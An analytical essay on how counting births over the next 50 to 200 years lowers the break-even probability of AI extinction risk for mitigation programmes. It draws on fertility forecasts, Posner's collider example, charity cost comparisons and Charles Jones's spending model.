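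Forecasts disagree mainly about how fast fertility will change and in which direction. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fit a model to fertility in 236 countries since 1950, separating the changes all countries share from each country's own trend. The shared part peaked in 1978. Fertility is now falling because of the country trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off. The steepest falls are in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, the groups whose larger families were expected to keep the world average up. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Thailand and Colombia both recorded about 1.0 births per woman in 2024.

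Their explanation is more speculative. They find that none of the usual causes, such as income, housing costs or women's education, accounts for the pattern, and they conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back up to 2.1. The forecast depends on the downward trends continuing, but it doesn't depend on this conjecture.

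Part of the evidence for an early peak is a direct count of births. In recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%, which is large for a short-range projection. But those countries were expected to have only about 17.7 million births (1.65 million divided by 9.3%), around an eighth of the world total. For the other seven-eighths, the case for an early peak rests on trends.

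The timing of the peak depends most on Africa, where fertility is still almost 4 births per woman. The UN expects it to fall below 3 by 2050 and approach 2 by the end of the century. Nigeria already has nearly as many births as China. The early peak is quite likely if African fertility falls as fast as Latin America's did. If it follows the UN's path instead, low birth rates in places like Bogotá and Bangkok won't be enough to bring the peak forward by thirty years.

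We can estimate the number of births from the forecast peak. The Population Institute (2025) gives the UN's medium projection for 2050 as 9.6 billion, growing by 40 million a year, which implies about 9.8 billion people in 2056. The forecast peak of 9 billion is 0.8 billion lower. Almost all of that gap must come from fewer births, since few people born in the thirty years before 2056 would die by then. The UN projects about 4 billion births over those thirty years, so the earlier peak implies about 3.2 billion.

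Births equal deaths when the population peaks. The UN's figures imply about 95 million deaths a year in 2050 (135 million births less 40 million of growth) and slightly more by 2056, so births at a peak that year would be a little under 100 million. Later births depend on how low fertility settles. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess about 1 child per woman for East Asia, 1.2 for Latin America, 1.5 for northern Europe and 1.8 for very religious societies. A world average of about 1.55 would make each generation three-quarters the size of the one before. On that assumption, total births come to about 5 billion over 50 years, 8 billion over 100 and 11 billion over 200.

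The early peak gives about a quarter fewer added people than the UN's medium path at 50 years, and about a third fewer at 100. It still gives more births than the UN's low variant, so the disagreement falls within the range the UN already publishes. For a 50-year horizon, it matters less than whether to count people who would never be born.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are also less certain than the headlines about their paper suggest. They say they do not know whether fertility will recover. Their best guess is a small rebound as women who have put off having children have them, and little further recovery unless society changes a great deal.

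### After 2100

Standard UN projections stop at 2100, so a 200-year horizon needs assumptions for the 126 years after that. The simplest is that births level off. In 2004 the UN extended its projections to 2300. According to the Inter-American Dialogue's *World Population to 2300*, the medium scenario had fertility settling at around two children per woman and population at around 9 billion in 2300. *Dimensions of global population projections* points out that all the fertility scenarios in that study were very close to replacement, so the UN assumed the levelling-off rather than finding it.

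If births stay at 110 million a year from 2100, 12.2 billion people will be born in the next 100 years and 23 billion in the next 200. Each century after that adds another 11 billion, so the total grows without limit.

*Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) extends the UN's method of generating many possible population paths and combines it with the judgement of a panel of experts. According to Nater's summary in *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (2023), the resulting world population in 2300 is likely to be between 2 and 26 billion, with a median of 7.5 billion. If people then live to about 90, a steady population of 7.5 billion would have 83 million births a year. If annual births declined gradually from 110 million in 2100 to 83 million in 2300, about 22 billion people would be born over the next 200 years, close to the levelling-off figure. But the range is too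 wide to put much weight on the median.

The other possibility is that births shrink with every generation. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows the UN's medium projection to 2100 and then moves every country gradually towards the same low fertility rate. One of the rates it uses is 1.66 children per woman, the American figure for 2020. About a third of people already live in countries with lower fertility, so this rate isn't extreme.

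At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about four-fifths the size of the one before. If a generation takes 30 years and births in the first one after 2100 total F, all births from then on add up to

F + 0.8F + 0.64F + … = F ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5F

F is about 3 billion, so about 15 billion people would ever be born after 2100. Adding the 9.4 billion future births before then gives a total of about 24 billion. Using the full cohort-component method, Spears and colleagues find that sustained low fertility could leave only 26 billion births to come, compared with 120 billion so far.

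About 18 billion of those 24 billion people, or three-quarters, would be born in the next 200 years. Counting the whole future instead of only those 200 years would then add about 6 billion people, although the difference is usually assumed to be astronomical. At a lower fertility rate of 1.2 children per woman, roughly the East Asian rate, the 200-year total would still be about 15 billion, because most of the births in either case come before the decline has had time to compound.

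Fertility could also recover. Spears and colleagues model a return to replacement fertility starting in different years. If the return starts in 2125, population settles at about 8 billion. If it starts in 2175, population could settle at 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility falls first. They assume that people eventually live to 100, so a population of 8 billion would have about 80 million births a year, and one of 2 to 4 billion would have 20 to 40 million. The earlier recovery gives about 20 billion births over 200 years.

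In an earlier version of the paper, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) estimated that a 30-year delay would make the final population about 19% smaller. This matches the four-fifths rule, since the population would shrink for one more generation.

The record so far gives little sign that fertility will recover. The 2023 version lists 27 countries where lifetime fertility has fallen below 1.9 among women born since 1950, and it has not returned to 2 in any of them. Raftery and Ševčíková's median population projection is fairly high, but they still estimate a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250. However, the record covers only a few decades in a few dozen countries, and the next six or seven generations could behave differently over 200 years. For example, religious groups with large families could become a bigger share of the population, though research that Spears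 and colleagues cite finds that children don't follow their parents' family size closely enough to raise overall fertility much.

Falling births therefore seem a better default assumption for the 22nd century than constant births. They require only that low-fertility countries stay below replacement, as almost all have so far. For births to stay constant, fertility worldwide would have to return to about two children per woman within a few years of 2100.

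### Longer lives and AI

Longer lives would add very few people to these totals, because most of the additional years come after people have finished having children. Spears and colleagues tried a life expectancy of 120 in place of 100 and found that population depends far more on fertility. Longer lives do matter if an estimate counts life-years instead of people, since both living and future people would have more years.

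The exception would be medicine that let women have children much later. If the average age of mothers rose from 30 to 40 and each woman still had two children, each generation's births would be spread over 40 years instead of 30, so yearly births would be a quarter lower and fewer people would be born before any fixed date. People might use the extra time to have more children, however.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick remark that AI could change their whole forecast. It isn't obvious whether it would raise or lower fertility. Cheap automated childcare or much higher incomes might make a third child affordable, while better entertainment and artificial companions might make partners and children less appealing. A permanent change of half a child per woman starting in 2040 would raise or lower the 50-year total by a little over 1 billion births and the 100-year total by several times as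 much. Most projections extend past trends in fertility. This is a weakness when they are used for AI risk, because the relevant births are those that would happen if the catastrophe were avoided, and in many such futures people would be living with very advanced AI.

### Added people by horizon

The table counts births from the end of 2026. The number in brackets is births per person alive today, based on a current population of 8.3 billion. The early-peak row uses Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's peak and a fertility rate of about 1.55 after it. The low and high rows keep the half-child difference in fertility after 2100.

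| Scenario | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN high variant, continued | 8.7 billion (1.0) | 19 billion (2.3) | 49 billion (5.9) |
| UN medium, then level births | 6.6 billion (0.8) | 12 billion (1.5) | 23 billion (2.8) |
| UN medium, then births shrinking by a fifth per generation | 6.6 billion (0.8) | 12 billion (1.4) | 18 billion (2.2) |
| Early peak in 2056 | 5.0 billion (0.6) | 8.2 billion (1.0) | 11 billion (1.4) |
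| UN low variant, continued | 4.7 billion (0.6) | 7.1 billion (0.9) | 8.7 billion (1.0) |

The 49 billion figure is implausible because it would mean about 27 billion people alive in 2226, more than the top of Raftery and Ševčíková's range for 2300. Without that row, a 50-year horizon adds between about 0.6 and 0.8 people for each person alive today, and a 100-year horizon adds between 0.9 and 1.5. Doubling the horizon to 200 years doubles the number of added people only if births level off. If the peak comes early, the second century adds about 3 billion people, fewer than the next thirty years will.

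## How added births lower the break-even probability

The stakes multiplier m, which divides the present-generation baseline, depends on the birth totals and on whether one counts people or years of life.

### A programme for the whole world

An illustrative programme would cost $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and remove 10% of the risk that AI soon causes human extinction. The calculation counts the 8.3 billion people alive today and values each statistical life at $1.5 million. Nobody has proposed such a programme, and the 10% is a guess. The $1.5 million is a round figure, set well below the American $14 million because most of the world is much poorer.

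The 8.3 billion people alive today are then worth $1.5 million each, or $12,450 trillion in total. The programme costs 0.096% of that, so the break-even risk reduction is 0.096 percentage points. Since the programme removes a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability is 0.96%.

The programme costs about $1,450 per person alive, and at the threshold it lowers each person's chance of dying by just under 1 in 1,000. That is about the largest change in risk that values per statistical life are meant for.

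### Counting heads

If extinction comes soon enough that almost all 8.3 billion people are still alive, and people who would never be born count as they do on the total view, then by headcount

m = 1 + (births within the horizon ÷ people alive today)

On the UN's medium projection, births over the next 50 years add 0.8 people per living person. This raises m to 1.8 and lowers the break-even probability from 0.96% to 0.54%. Over 100 years, m is 2.5 and the break-even probability is 0.39%. Over 200 years, if births shrink by a fifth per generation after 2100, m is 3.2 and the break-even probability is 0.30%. If births level off instead, m is 3.8 and the break-even probability is 0.25%. If world population peaks in 2056, earlier than in the medium projection, the break-even probabilities are about 0.60% over 50 years, 0.48% over 100 and 0.40% over 200.

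Most of the fall in the break-even probability comes from the first 50 years of births, which lower it by 0.42 points. The next 50 years lower it by another 0.15, and the whole second century by between 0.09 and 0.14. Falling birth rates explain only part of this slowdown. The break-even probability is the baseline divided by m, so each extra billion people lowers it by less than the previous billion did, even if births never decline.

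### Counting years of life

Life-years give newborns extra weight, so adding them raises m further.

How much further the break-even probability falls depends on how many years an average living person has left. GeoRank, a statistics site that publishes life tables based on UN data, puts world life expectancy at birth in 2026 at 73.8 years. A 30-year-old can expect another 48.0 years and a 40-year-old another 38.8. Remaining years fall almost in a straight line with age, so the average across everyone is close to the figure for a person of average age. The mean age of people alive today is about 34, and a 34-year-old can expect another 44.3 years. The average over all age groups is slightly higher, about 45 years, because the very old still have a few years left at ages where a straight line would have reached zero. A newborn therefore has about 1.6 times as many years to lose as the average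 living person (73.8 ÷ 45).

Subtracting the average age from life expectancy at birth understates how long people have left to live, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die before reaching that age. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) uses this method in an openly rough estimate, subtracting a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 years lost per person. With those figures, a newborn would count for 2.2 living people. In the 2026 life table, someone aged 38 has 40.7 years left.

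People born later will probably live longer than the table implies, since it holds death rates at their current level. Population Education (2025) reports a UN projection that life expectancy will reach about 77 years by 2054. If the added people lived to 80 on average and today's population lived no longer than the table implies, the ratio would be 1.8. The ratio would reach 2, the weight that Jones gives a newborn in his spending model, only if the added people lived to 90 on average. A weight of 2 is therefore somewhat high as a measure of life-years alone.

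With a newborn weight of 1.6 and a 100-year horizon, m is 1 + 1.6 × 1.5, or 3.4. With a weight of 2, m is 4. The table shows the break-even probability for the $12 trillion programme, with m in brackets.

| Who counts | Headcount | Life-years (newborn counts 1.6) | Newborn counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.96% (1) | 0.96% (1) | 0.96% (1) |
| Also births within 50 years | 0.54% (1.8) | 0.42% (2.3) | 0.37% (2.6) |
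| Also births within 100 years | 0.39% (2.5) | 0.28% (3.4) | 0.24% (4.0) |
| Also births within 200 years, shrinking after 2100 | 0.30% (3.2) | 0.21% (4.5) | 0.18% (5.4) |
| Also births within 200 years, level after 2100 | 0.25% (3.8) | 0.18% (5.5) | 0.15% (6.6) |

The life-year columns count a person born in year 99 for her whole life, though she would live nearly all of it after year 100. An estimate could instead count only the years lived before year 100. World population should average a little under 10 billion over the century, which comes to about 980 billion life-years, compared with 374 billion for the people alive today. That makes m about 2.6 instead of 3.4, almost the same as its value by headcount. Anyone who reports life-years over "the next century" should state which count they mean.

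US regulators have already argued about whether to give the young extra weight. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued guidance that valued a statistical life under 18 at twice an adult's. According to Product Safety Letter's *What's a Child Worth Asks CPSC Staff in Literature Review* (2018), agency staff had reviewed four papers and found child-to-adult ratios from 1.2 to 3, with 1.7 in the paper closest to their criteria. The Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Consumer Agency Doubles Values for Reducing Children’s Risks* reports that the agency also cited the priority society gives to children's safety.

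CPSC reversed the policy in February 2026. *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (CPSC, 2026) cites a mismatch with other federal guidance and flaws in the method. In a press release, CPSC (2026) also described the old policy as "double-counting the lives of children". That description does not fit a life-year measure, which counts each child once and records a bigger loss than for an adult.

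The research behind the doubling is also of limited use here, because it concerns what parents will pay to protect children who already exist. A parent's willingness to pay for a bicycle helmet is weak evidence of the value of someone who might be conceived in 2090. Headcount is the more cautious measure, and it matches how American agencies value lives now.

### A later catastrophe

All these figures assume that extinction comes soon. Lewis points out that if only people who exist now count, the same reduction in risk is worth less ten years from now, because some of them will have died and the rest will be older.

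According to the life table, the remaining years of people alive today will fall from 45 per person to about 19 by year 30. This raises the baseline break-even probability from 0.96% to about 2.3% for an extinction in that year. With a 100-year horizon measured in life-years, the threshold rises only from 0.28% to about 0.36%, because most of the people counted have not yet been born. So m almost doubles, from 3.4 to about 6.3. The choice of horizon therefore matters more to someone who expects the danger in the 2050s than to someone who expects it in 2028.

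### When m changes a decision

Counting added people changes the verdict on a programme only if the estimated risk lies between the new threshold and the old one. For the $12 trillion programme with a 100-year headcount, that range is 0.39% to 0.96%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.6% would reject the programme if only living people counted and approve it if the next century of births counted too. Someone who puts it at 5% would approve the programme even if only living people counted, and someone who puts it at 0.1% would reject it on every row of the table.

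Few published estimates fall in so narrow a band. The superforecasters' 0.73% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is in it, but that figure covers any event that kills a tenth of humanity. Their estimate for extinction alone would be lower and might fall below the band. Suppose people's estimates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, with as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. An m of 2.5 would then change the verdict for about 13% of people, and an m of 4 for about 20%.

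The band also moves with how well people think the programme works. A person who puts the risk at 5% but thinks the programme would remove only a hundredth of it expects a cut of 0.05 percentage points. That is less than the 0.096 points needed to break even when only living people are counted, but more than the 0.039 points needed when births over the next 100 years are included. Despite her high estimate of the risk, whether she thinks the programme breaks even still depends on the horizon.

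### Posner's doubling

One early cost-benefit calculation did fall inside the band. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner compared the cost of guarding against several disasters with the losses they would cause. He set aside super-intelligent machines as too far off. For extinction, he counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that number to allow for future lives not lived, and valued each life at $50,000. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, gives the total as $600 trillion.

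Posner's doubling corresponds to m = 2 by headcount. At about 130 million births a year, 6 billion extra people would take about 46 years to be born, so he in effect used a horizon of that length.

Posner applied the $600 trillion to a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A few physicists had asked whether its collisions could produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might convert all the matter around it and destroy the Earth. He put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year for ten years. Discounted at 3%, those benefits exceed its $1.7 billion cost by about $400 million.

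He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year. Multiplying that by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's life after discounting. This turns the $400 million net benefit into a $100 million loss, so the collider should not run.

Without the doubling, extinction costs $300 trillion and the expected loss is $250 million, which leaves the collider with a net benefit of $150 million. The highest risk at which the collider still pays for itself is about 1 in 6 million a year if only living people count and about 1 in 12 million with the doubling. Posner's probability lies between these two thresholds, so counting future people reverses the result. Adding people lowers both the highest risk that society should tolerate from a dangerous activity and the lowest risk at which a protective programme is worth its cost.

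Parson is unimpressed by the exercise because of "the extreme malleability of the numbers". Posner got the 1 in 10 million by interpolating between two laboratories' upper limits. CERN, the European laboratory, had put the limit at 1 in 500 million a year, which would make the expected loss $10 million. Brookhaven's team later settled on 1 in 500,000, which would make the expected loss about $10 billion. Doubling the deaths does not change the verdict with either figure. Parson also notes that if the benefits were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would not be worth building even if it were perfectly safe.

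Posner's value per life was even more arbitrary. He accepted the usual few million dollars for ordinary risks but cut it a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for this persuasive. Under this rule, an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people costs $3,000 trillion, because it is likely enough for each life to be valued at $2 million. A less likely asteroid that kills all 6 billion people and prevents 6 billion more lives costs only $600 trillion. The rule therefore treats the death of a quarter of humanity as five times as bad as extinction. This anomaly would remain with any horizon between 50 and 200 years.

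Parson doubts that people use such calculations to settle real decisions, except to justify choices they have already made. He thinks the collider dispute was really about how much risk a society should accept for knowledge. But he grants that putting numbers on the problem makes people ask what the research is worth and what dangers it brings.

His criticism also applies to the AI example, which doesn't assume a probability of catastrophe but still requires a value per life and a share of the risk removed. Valuing a life at $5 million instead of $1.5 million would lower the baseline threshold from 0.96% to 0.29%, a bigger change than adding a century of births by headcount. An analyst could therefore reach a preferred verdict by adjusting the value per life, with little need to change the horizon.

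### A factor of two to four against the other unknowns

The share of the risk that a programme would remove is even harder to establish, and estimates of it rely on rough proxies.

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, which is based on 2014 economic data, uses asteroids and climate change as stand-ins for AI. It estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01 points by 2100 would cost from $1.1 billion a year through geoengineering to $3.5 trillion a year through emissions cuts. Asteroid defence, scaled up to give the same reduction, would cost $58 billion a year.

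Over the 86 years analysed, and without discounting, those annual sums come to about $95 billion to $1 trillion for geoengineering, $5 trillion for asteroid defence and more than $100 trillion for emissions cuts. At $1.5 million per life, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1.2 trillion if only people alive today count and $3.1 trillion with a 100-year headcount. Either benefit exceeds the cost of geoengineering but not that of asteroid defence or emissions cuts. The comparison is crude because it covers different dangers and ignores the other benefits of climate policy, but the costs differ so much that increasing the benefit by a factor of 2.5 changes none of the three results.

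For AI, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* bases its estimate on the field as a whole. It assumes that the AI safety community has between 300 and 10,000 members, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year and has worked for three to seven years, and that together they have lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. The resulting cost of a 0.01-point reduction ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The top figure is nearly 700 times the bottom one, mainly because nobody knows what the field has achieved. The field could even have done harm, for instance by drawing attention to how powerful AI might become and so encouraging companies to build it.

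Even $1.25 billion is about a thousandth of the $1.2 trillion that such a reduction is worth to people alive today. If the model is even roughly right, small AI safety programmes pass an ordinary cost-benefit test whether or not it counts future people. The harder test for these programmes is whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

### Cheap ways to save lives

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that several health programmes, including mosquito nets and vitamin A supplements, save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. Most of the people they save are young children. The global example values one life at $1.5 million. At $5,000 per life, a donor can save 300 people with that amount.

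Nobody could spend $12 trillion saving lives at $5,000 each. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, and saving all of them at that price would take $3 billion a year. A $10 billion programme gives a fairer comparison, because the charities could spend that much over several years and save 2 million lives. To save as many people alive today in expectation, an AI programme would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.024 percentage points. If it removes 1% of the risk, its break-even probability is 2.4%. Including the people who would be born over the next century, by headcount, lowers that to about 1%.

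Many people believe the risk is somewhere between 1% and 2.4%, so the horizon could matter more here than it did for the $12 trillion programme. In life-years, a child saved from malaria also counts for about 1.6 average people, which raises the baseline to 3.9%. (The true figure is slightly lower, since the children are mostly African and life expectancy in Africa is about 65.) The 100-year horizon then lowers the break-even probability to 1.1%, a little higher than by headcount. Counting life-years therefore makes AI work look better against its own cost but slightly worse against charities that save children.

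The effectiveness of the spending is again more uncertain than the headcount. At $5,000 per life, a 0.01-point cut in risk is worth $4.2 billion if only people alive today count and about $10 billion with a 100-year headcount. The *Thresholds* model's cost estimates for that cut are all below $4.2 billion, so AI safety research beats the charities even without added people. Lewis assumes that $1 billion a year removes about 1% of an extinction risk of 1% per century, which implies a cost of about $77 billion for the same cut. He gets an average cost of $9,200 per life-year and concludes that the work compares badly with the best global health programmes but well with extra health spending in rich countries. Using an m of 2.5 doesn't reverse the result from either the *Thresholds* model or Lewis's estimate.

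Passing this test does not mean that a donor should pay the break-even price. *Thresholds* gives the example of a pair of headphones that its author values at $6,000 or more but can buy for under $500. A donor who has decided to work on AI risk should look for the cheapest risk reduction available, and m does not help with that search. If two programmes guard against the same extinction, m multiplies both benefits equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

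The comparison with charities has so far counted future people only on the AI programme's side. But a girl saved by a mosquito net this year may have children in the 2050s, grandchildren in the 2080s and great-grandchildren in the 2110s. If fertility stays near replacement and each parent gets half the credit for a child, saving her adds about three births within 100 years. Her multiplier would then be about 4 by headcount, higher than the 2.5 for humanity as a whole because many living people are past having children. Counting descendants on both sides would raise the AI programme's break-even probability against the charities from 2.4% to about 3.9%.

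A saved life may not lead to a larger population, because parents who lose fewer children may choose to have fewer. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, compare three models of fertility. In the first, social norms fix family size, so extra survivors lead to a permanently larger population. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so it drifts back to the same ceiling, and the saved girl's descendants partly replace other people's descendants. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, the outcome depends on wages and wealth, which change when more workers share the same capital.

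The published version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), avoids this complication by adding capital along with people. Saving a life with nets costs about $5,000, and providing that person with an average share of the world's capital costs about $40,000 more. A donor can therefore enlarge the population and the economy in the same proportion for about $45,000 per person. Wages and family sizes stay the same, so future births rise in that proportion too. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the example literally over the very long run, because the model would have to hold indefinitely. Over a 100-year horizon, it has to hold for only three or four generations. If it does, m applies equally to both uses of the money, and the $10 billion AI programme breaks even with the package at a risk of about 0.27%, whether the horizon is 50 or 200 years.

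## Charles Jones's estimate with one added generation

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what share of its income a society should spend on lowering the risk from AI, rather than taking a programme's cost as given. His main estimate counts only people alive today, and one variation adds a future generation of the same size.

### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, humanity passes through one dangerous period, and at the end of it AI either kills everyone or does not. During the period people divide their income between consumption, c, and mitigation, x, which is any spending that makes extinction less likely. They choose the x that makes this sum as large as possible:

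u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consuming c, δ(x) is the probability of extinction if they spend x on mitigation, and V is their wellbeing over the rest of their lives if they survive. The factor β discounts that later wellbeing by 1% a year. Spending more lowers the first term and makes people more likely to get the second. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI whatever happens, and he considers whether they should develop it in a separate 2024 paper.

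The probability of extinction falls with spending according to this function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ax)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and the parameter a sets how fast the removable part shrinks. Jones chooses a by setting ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. He sets ξ at one half, so a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that was left.

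The other baseline values are a 1% risk, half of which can be removed, a dangerous period of ten years, and $10 million per life. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. Jones treats this as the value of the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. By the end of the period she has only 30 years left, which lowers the value to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting.

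Adding future generations takes one more term. Jones replaces V with V + W_F, where

W_F = N_F × V_F

N_F is the number of future people relative to the number alive today, and V_F is the average value of one of their lives. Jones sets V_F at twice V because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. With N_F = 1, the value at stake is V + 2V, three times what it was without future people. In general, the stakes multiplier m is 1 + 2N_F.

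### What the added generation does to spending

Jones solves the model for the baseline values and then runs it 10 million times with values drawn uniformly at random. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

| | Only people alive today | With one added generation |
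|---|---|---|
| Baseline: best spending, share of GDP each year | 15.8% | 29.5% |
| Baseline: risk that remains | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| Simulations: mean spending | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| Simulations: median spending | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Simulations: runs with zero spending | 33.1% | 15.0% |
| Simulations: runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% |

In about 18% of the runs, the added generation turns a budget of zero into a positive one. Most of these runs have a low risk or spending that achieves little. The percentages depend on the ranges Jones picked. When he raises the highest possible risk from 2% to 10% and counts only the living, mean spending is 20.7%. A fivefold increase in the average risk therefore raises mean spending only slightly more than the added generation does.

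The 29.5% doesn't quite follow from the tripling that the paper describes. Solving Jones's equation with exactly three times the value at stake gives 27.4%, and reaching 29.5% takes a multiplier of about 3.67. That is the multiplier if living people lose ten years of remaining life while they wait for the catastrophe and newborns lose none, which is a reasonable way to count because people born later will not have aged in the meantime.

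### Why tripling the stakes does not triple spending

One reason is that people already buy the cheapest risk reduction for their own sake. The 15.8% of GDP they spend lowers the risk by 0.33 points, two-thirds of the half-point that spending can remove. Spending another 13.7% of GDP removes only 0.1 of the remaining 0.17 points.

If this were the only reason, tripling the stakes would add about 16 percentage points of GDP to optimal spending, whatever the starting level. Each further dollar would be worth three times as much as before, and with this risk function, spending has to rise by another 16% of GDP before an extra dollar reduces risk by only a third as much.

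The other reason is that each extra dollar of consumption becomes more valuable as people give up more. Jones assumes that this value is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. Someone who gives up 15.8% of her income values the next dollar about 1.4 times as much as she did at the start, and someone who gives up 29.5% values it twice as much. This lowers the increase from 16 points to about 12, or to just under 14 with the larger multiplier.

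Mean spending in the simulations rises more steeply than in the baseline, partly because some runs start from zero.

### Ten years of spending charged as one

All these spending shares are too high, because the model counts the benefit of ten years of mitigation but the cost of only one. Jones's own worked example shows the problem. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Yet at his baseline optimum, people pay 15.8% of GDP for ten years, a total of nearly 1.6 years' GDP, and remove only two-thirds of that risk.

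The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, and on that scale ten years of spending at 15.8% costs 1.58, but the equation he solves includes only 0.158. As a second check, Jones explains in his August 2025 slides that in the baseline case a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, while a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. In the paper's introduction, Jones handles the timing correctly by spreading a willingness to pay of just over one year's GDP over two decades, at about 5% a year.

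Charging for all ten years has the same effect in the equation as dividing the risk by ten. So the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%, and at the baseline risk of 1%, people who count only themselves should spend nothing. With the stakes tripled, they should spend about 2.7% of GDP a year. The added generation matters more after this correction, because at a 1% risk it now determines whether they should spend anything. The best level of spending would be zero in about four-fifths of the simulated runs if only living people counted, and in somewhat more than half with the added generation.

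Jones's broader argument for large budgets still holds if the risk is higher than his baseline. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, people alive today could justify spending about 8.3% of GDP a year, even if they bear the cost for the whole decade.

### The break-even probability

Jones also works out when the best budget is zero, and this condition gives a break-even probability. Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more wellbeing than it brings. In his approximate form, the first dollar is worth spending only if

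ξ × T × φ × δ₀ × 120 > 1

where T is the length of the period in years and 120 is the value of a life in years of consumption. The baseline values turn the left side into 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 120 × δ₀, or 300δ₀. The first dollar therefore breaks even at a risk of 1 in 300, or about 0.33%. With the added generation the left side triples, and the break-even probability falls to 0.11%.

The approximation replaces the exact effectiveness term, −T × ln(1 − ξ), with ξ × T. This works well when ξ is small, but when ξ is one half it gives 5 instead of 6.9. With the exact term, the thresholds are about 0.24% for people alive today and 0.08% with the added generation. Counting the cost of all ten years multiplies them by ten, to 2.4% and 0.79%. Jones's baseline risk of 1% falls between these two thresholds.

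These are the lowest thresholds his risk function allows, because every later dollar removes less risk than the first. The thresholds for modest programmes are only slightly higher. In the published model, a programme that costs 1% of GDP a year breaks even at 0.25%, compared with 0.24% for the first dollar.

### How many years of births N_F = 1 covers

Jones describes N_F as an "effective" number of future people, so a value of 1 could also stand for a larger group whose members each count for less. If everyone counts equally, a value of 1 means 8.3 billion additional people. At today's rate of 132 million births a year, it would take about 63 years for that many people to be born. The time is almost the same under the UN's medium projection, but it is about a century if world population peaks in the 2050s.

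The thresholds for other horizons follow from m = 1 + 2N_F, where N_F is the number of births per person alive today. On the UN's medium projection, m therefore has the same values as for the $12 trillion programme when a newborn counts double. The last column uses the exact effectiveness term and includes all ten years of spending.

| Who counts | m | Jones's approximation | Exact effectiveness term | Exact, ten years charged |
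|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1 | 0.33% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Also births within 50 years | 2.6 | 0.13% | 0.09% | 0.91% |
| Also Jones's added generation | 3.0 | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.79% |
| Also births within 100 years | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.59% |
| Also births within 200 years, shrinking after 2100 | 5.4 | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.44% |
| Also births within 200 years, level after 2100 | 6.6 | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.36% |

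In the last column, someone who puts the risk at 1% would spend nothing if they counted only people now alive, about 1% of GDP a year if they also counted 50 years of births, 6% with 100 years and 9% to 11% with 200. Someone who puts the risk at 0.2% would spend nothing in any row.

### How much risk the money removes

Jones has no data behind ξ or φ. Among the open questions in his slides for a July 2025 meeting, he listed the evidence on whether mitigation spending works. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones repeated the simple argument from the value of a life and noted that it ignores how effective the spending is.

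The inputs to the rough formula at the start of his paper are uncertain. The formula multiplies three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from one per cent more spending, the risk itself, and the 180 years of consumption. In March 2025 Jones used 0.01 and 1% for the first two. By July he was using 0.1 and 0.1%. The result was still 1.8% of GDP, because the new inputs made the risk ten times as responsive to spending but a tenth as large.

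Small changes to the baseline move the result as much as the added generation does. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the published optimum falls from 15.8% to 5.9%. If a year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the optimum falls to 7.2%. More effective spending can also lower the optimum. It is 12.5% when a year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk, because the spending removes most of that risk sooner.

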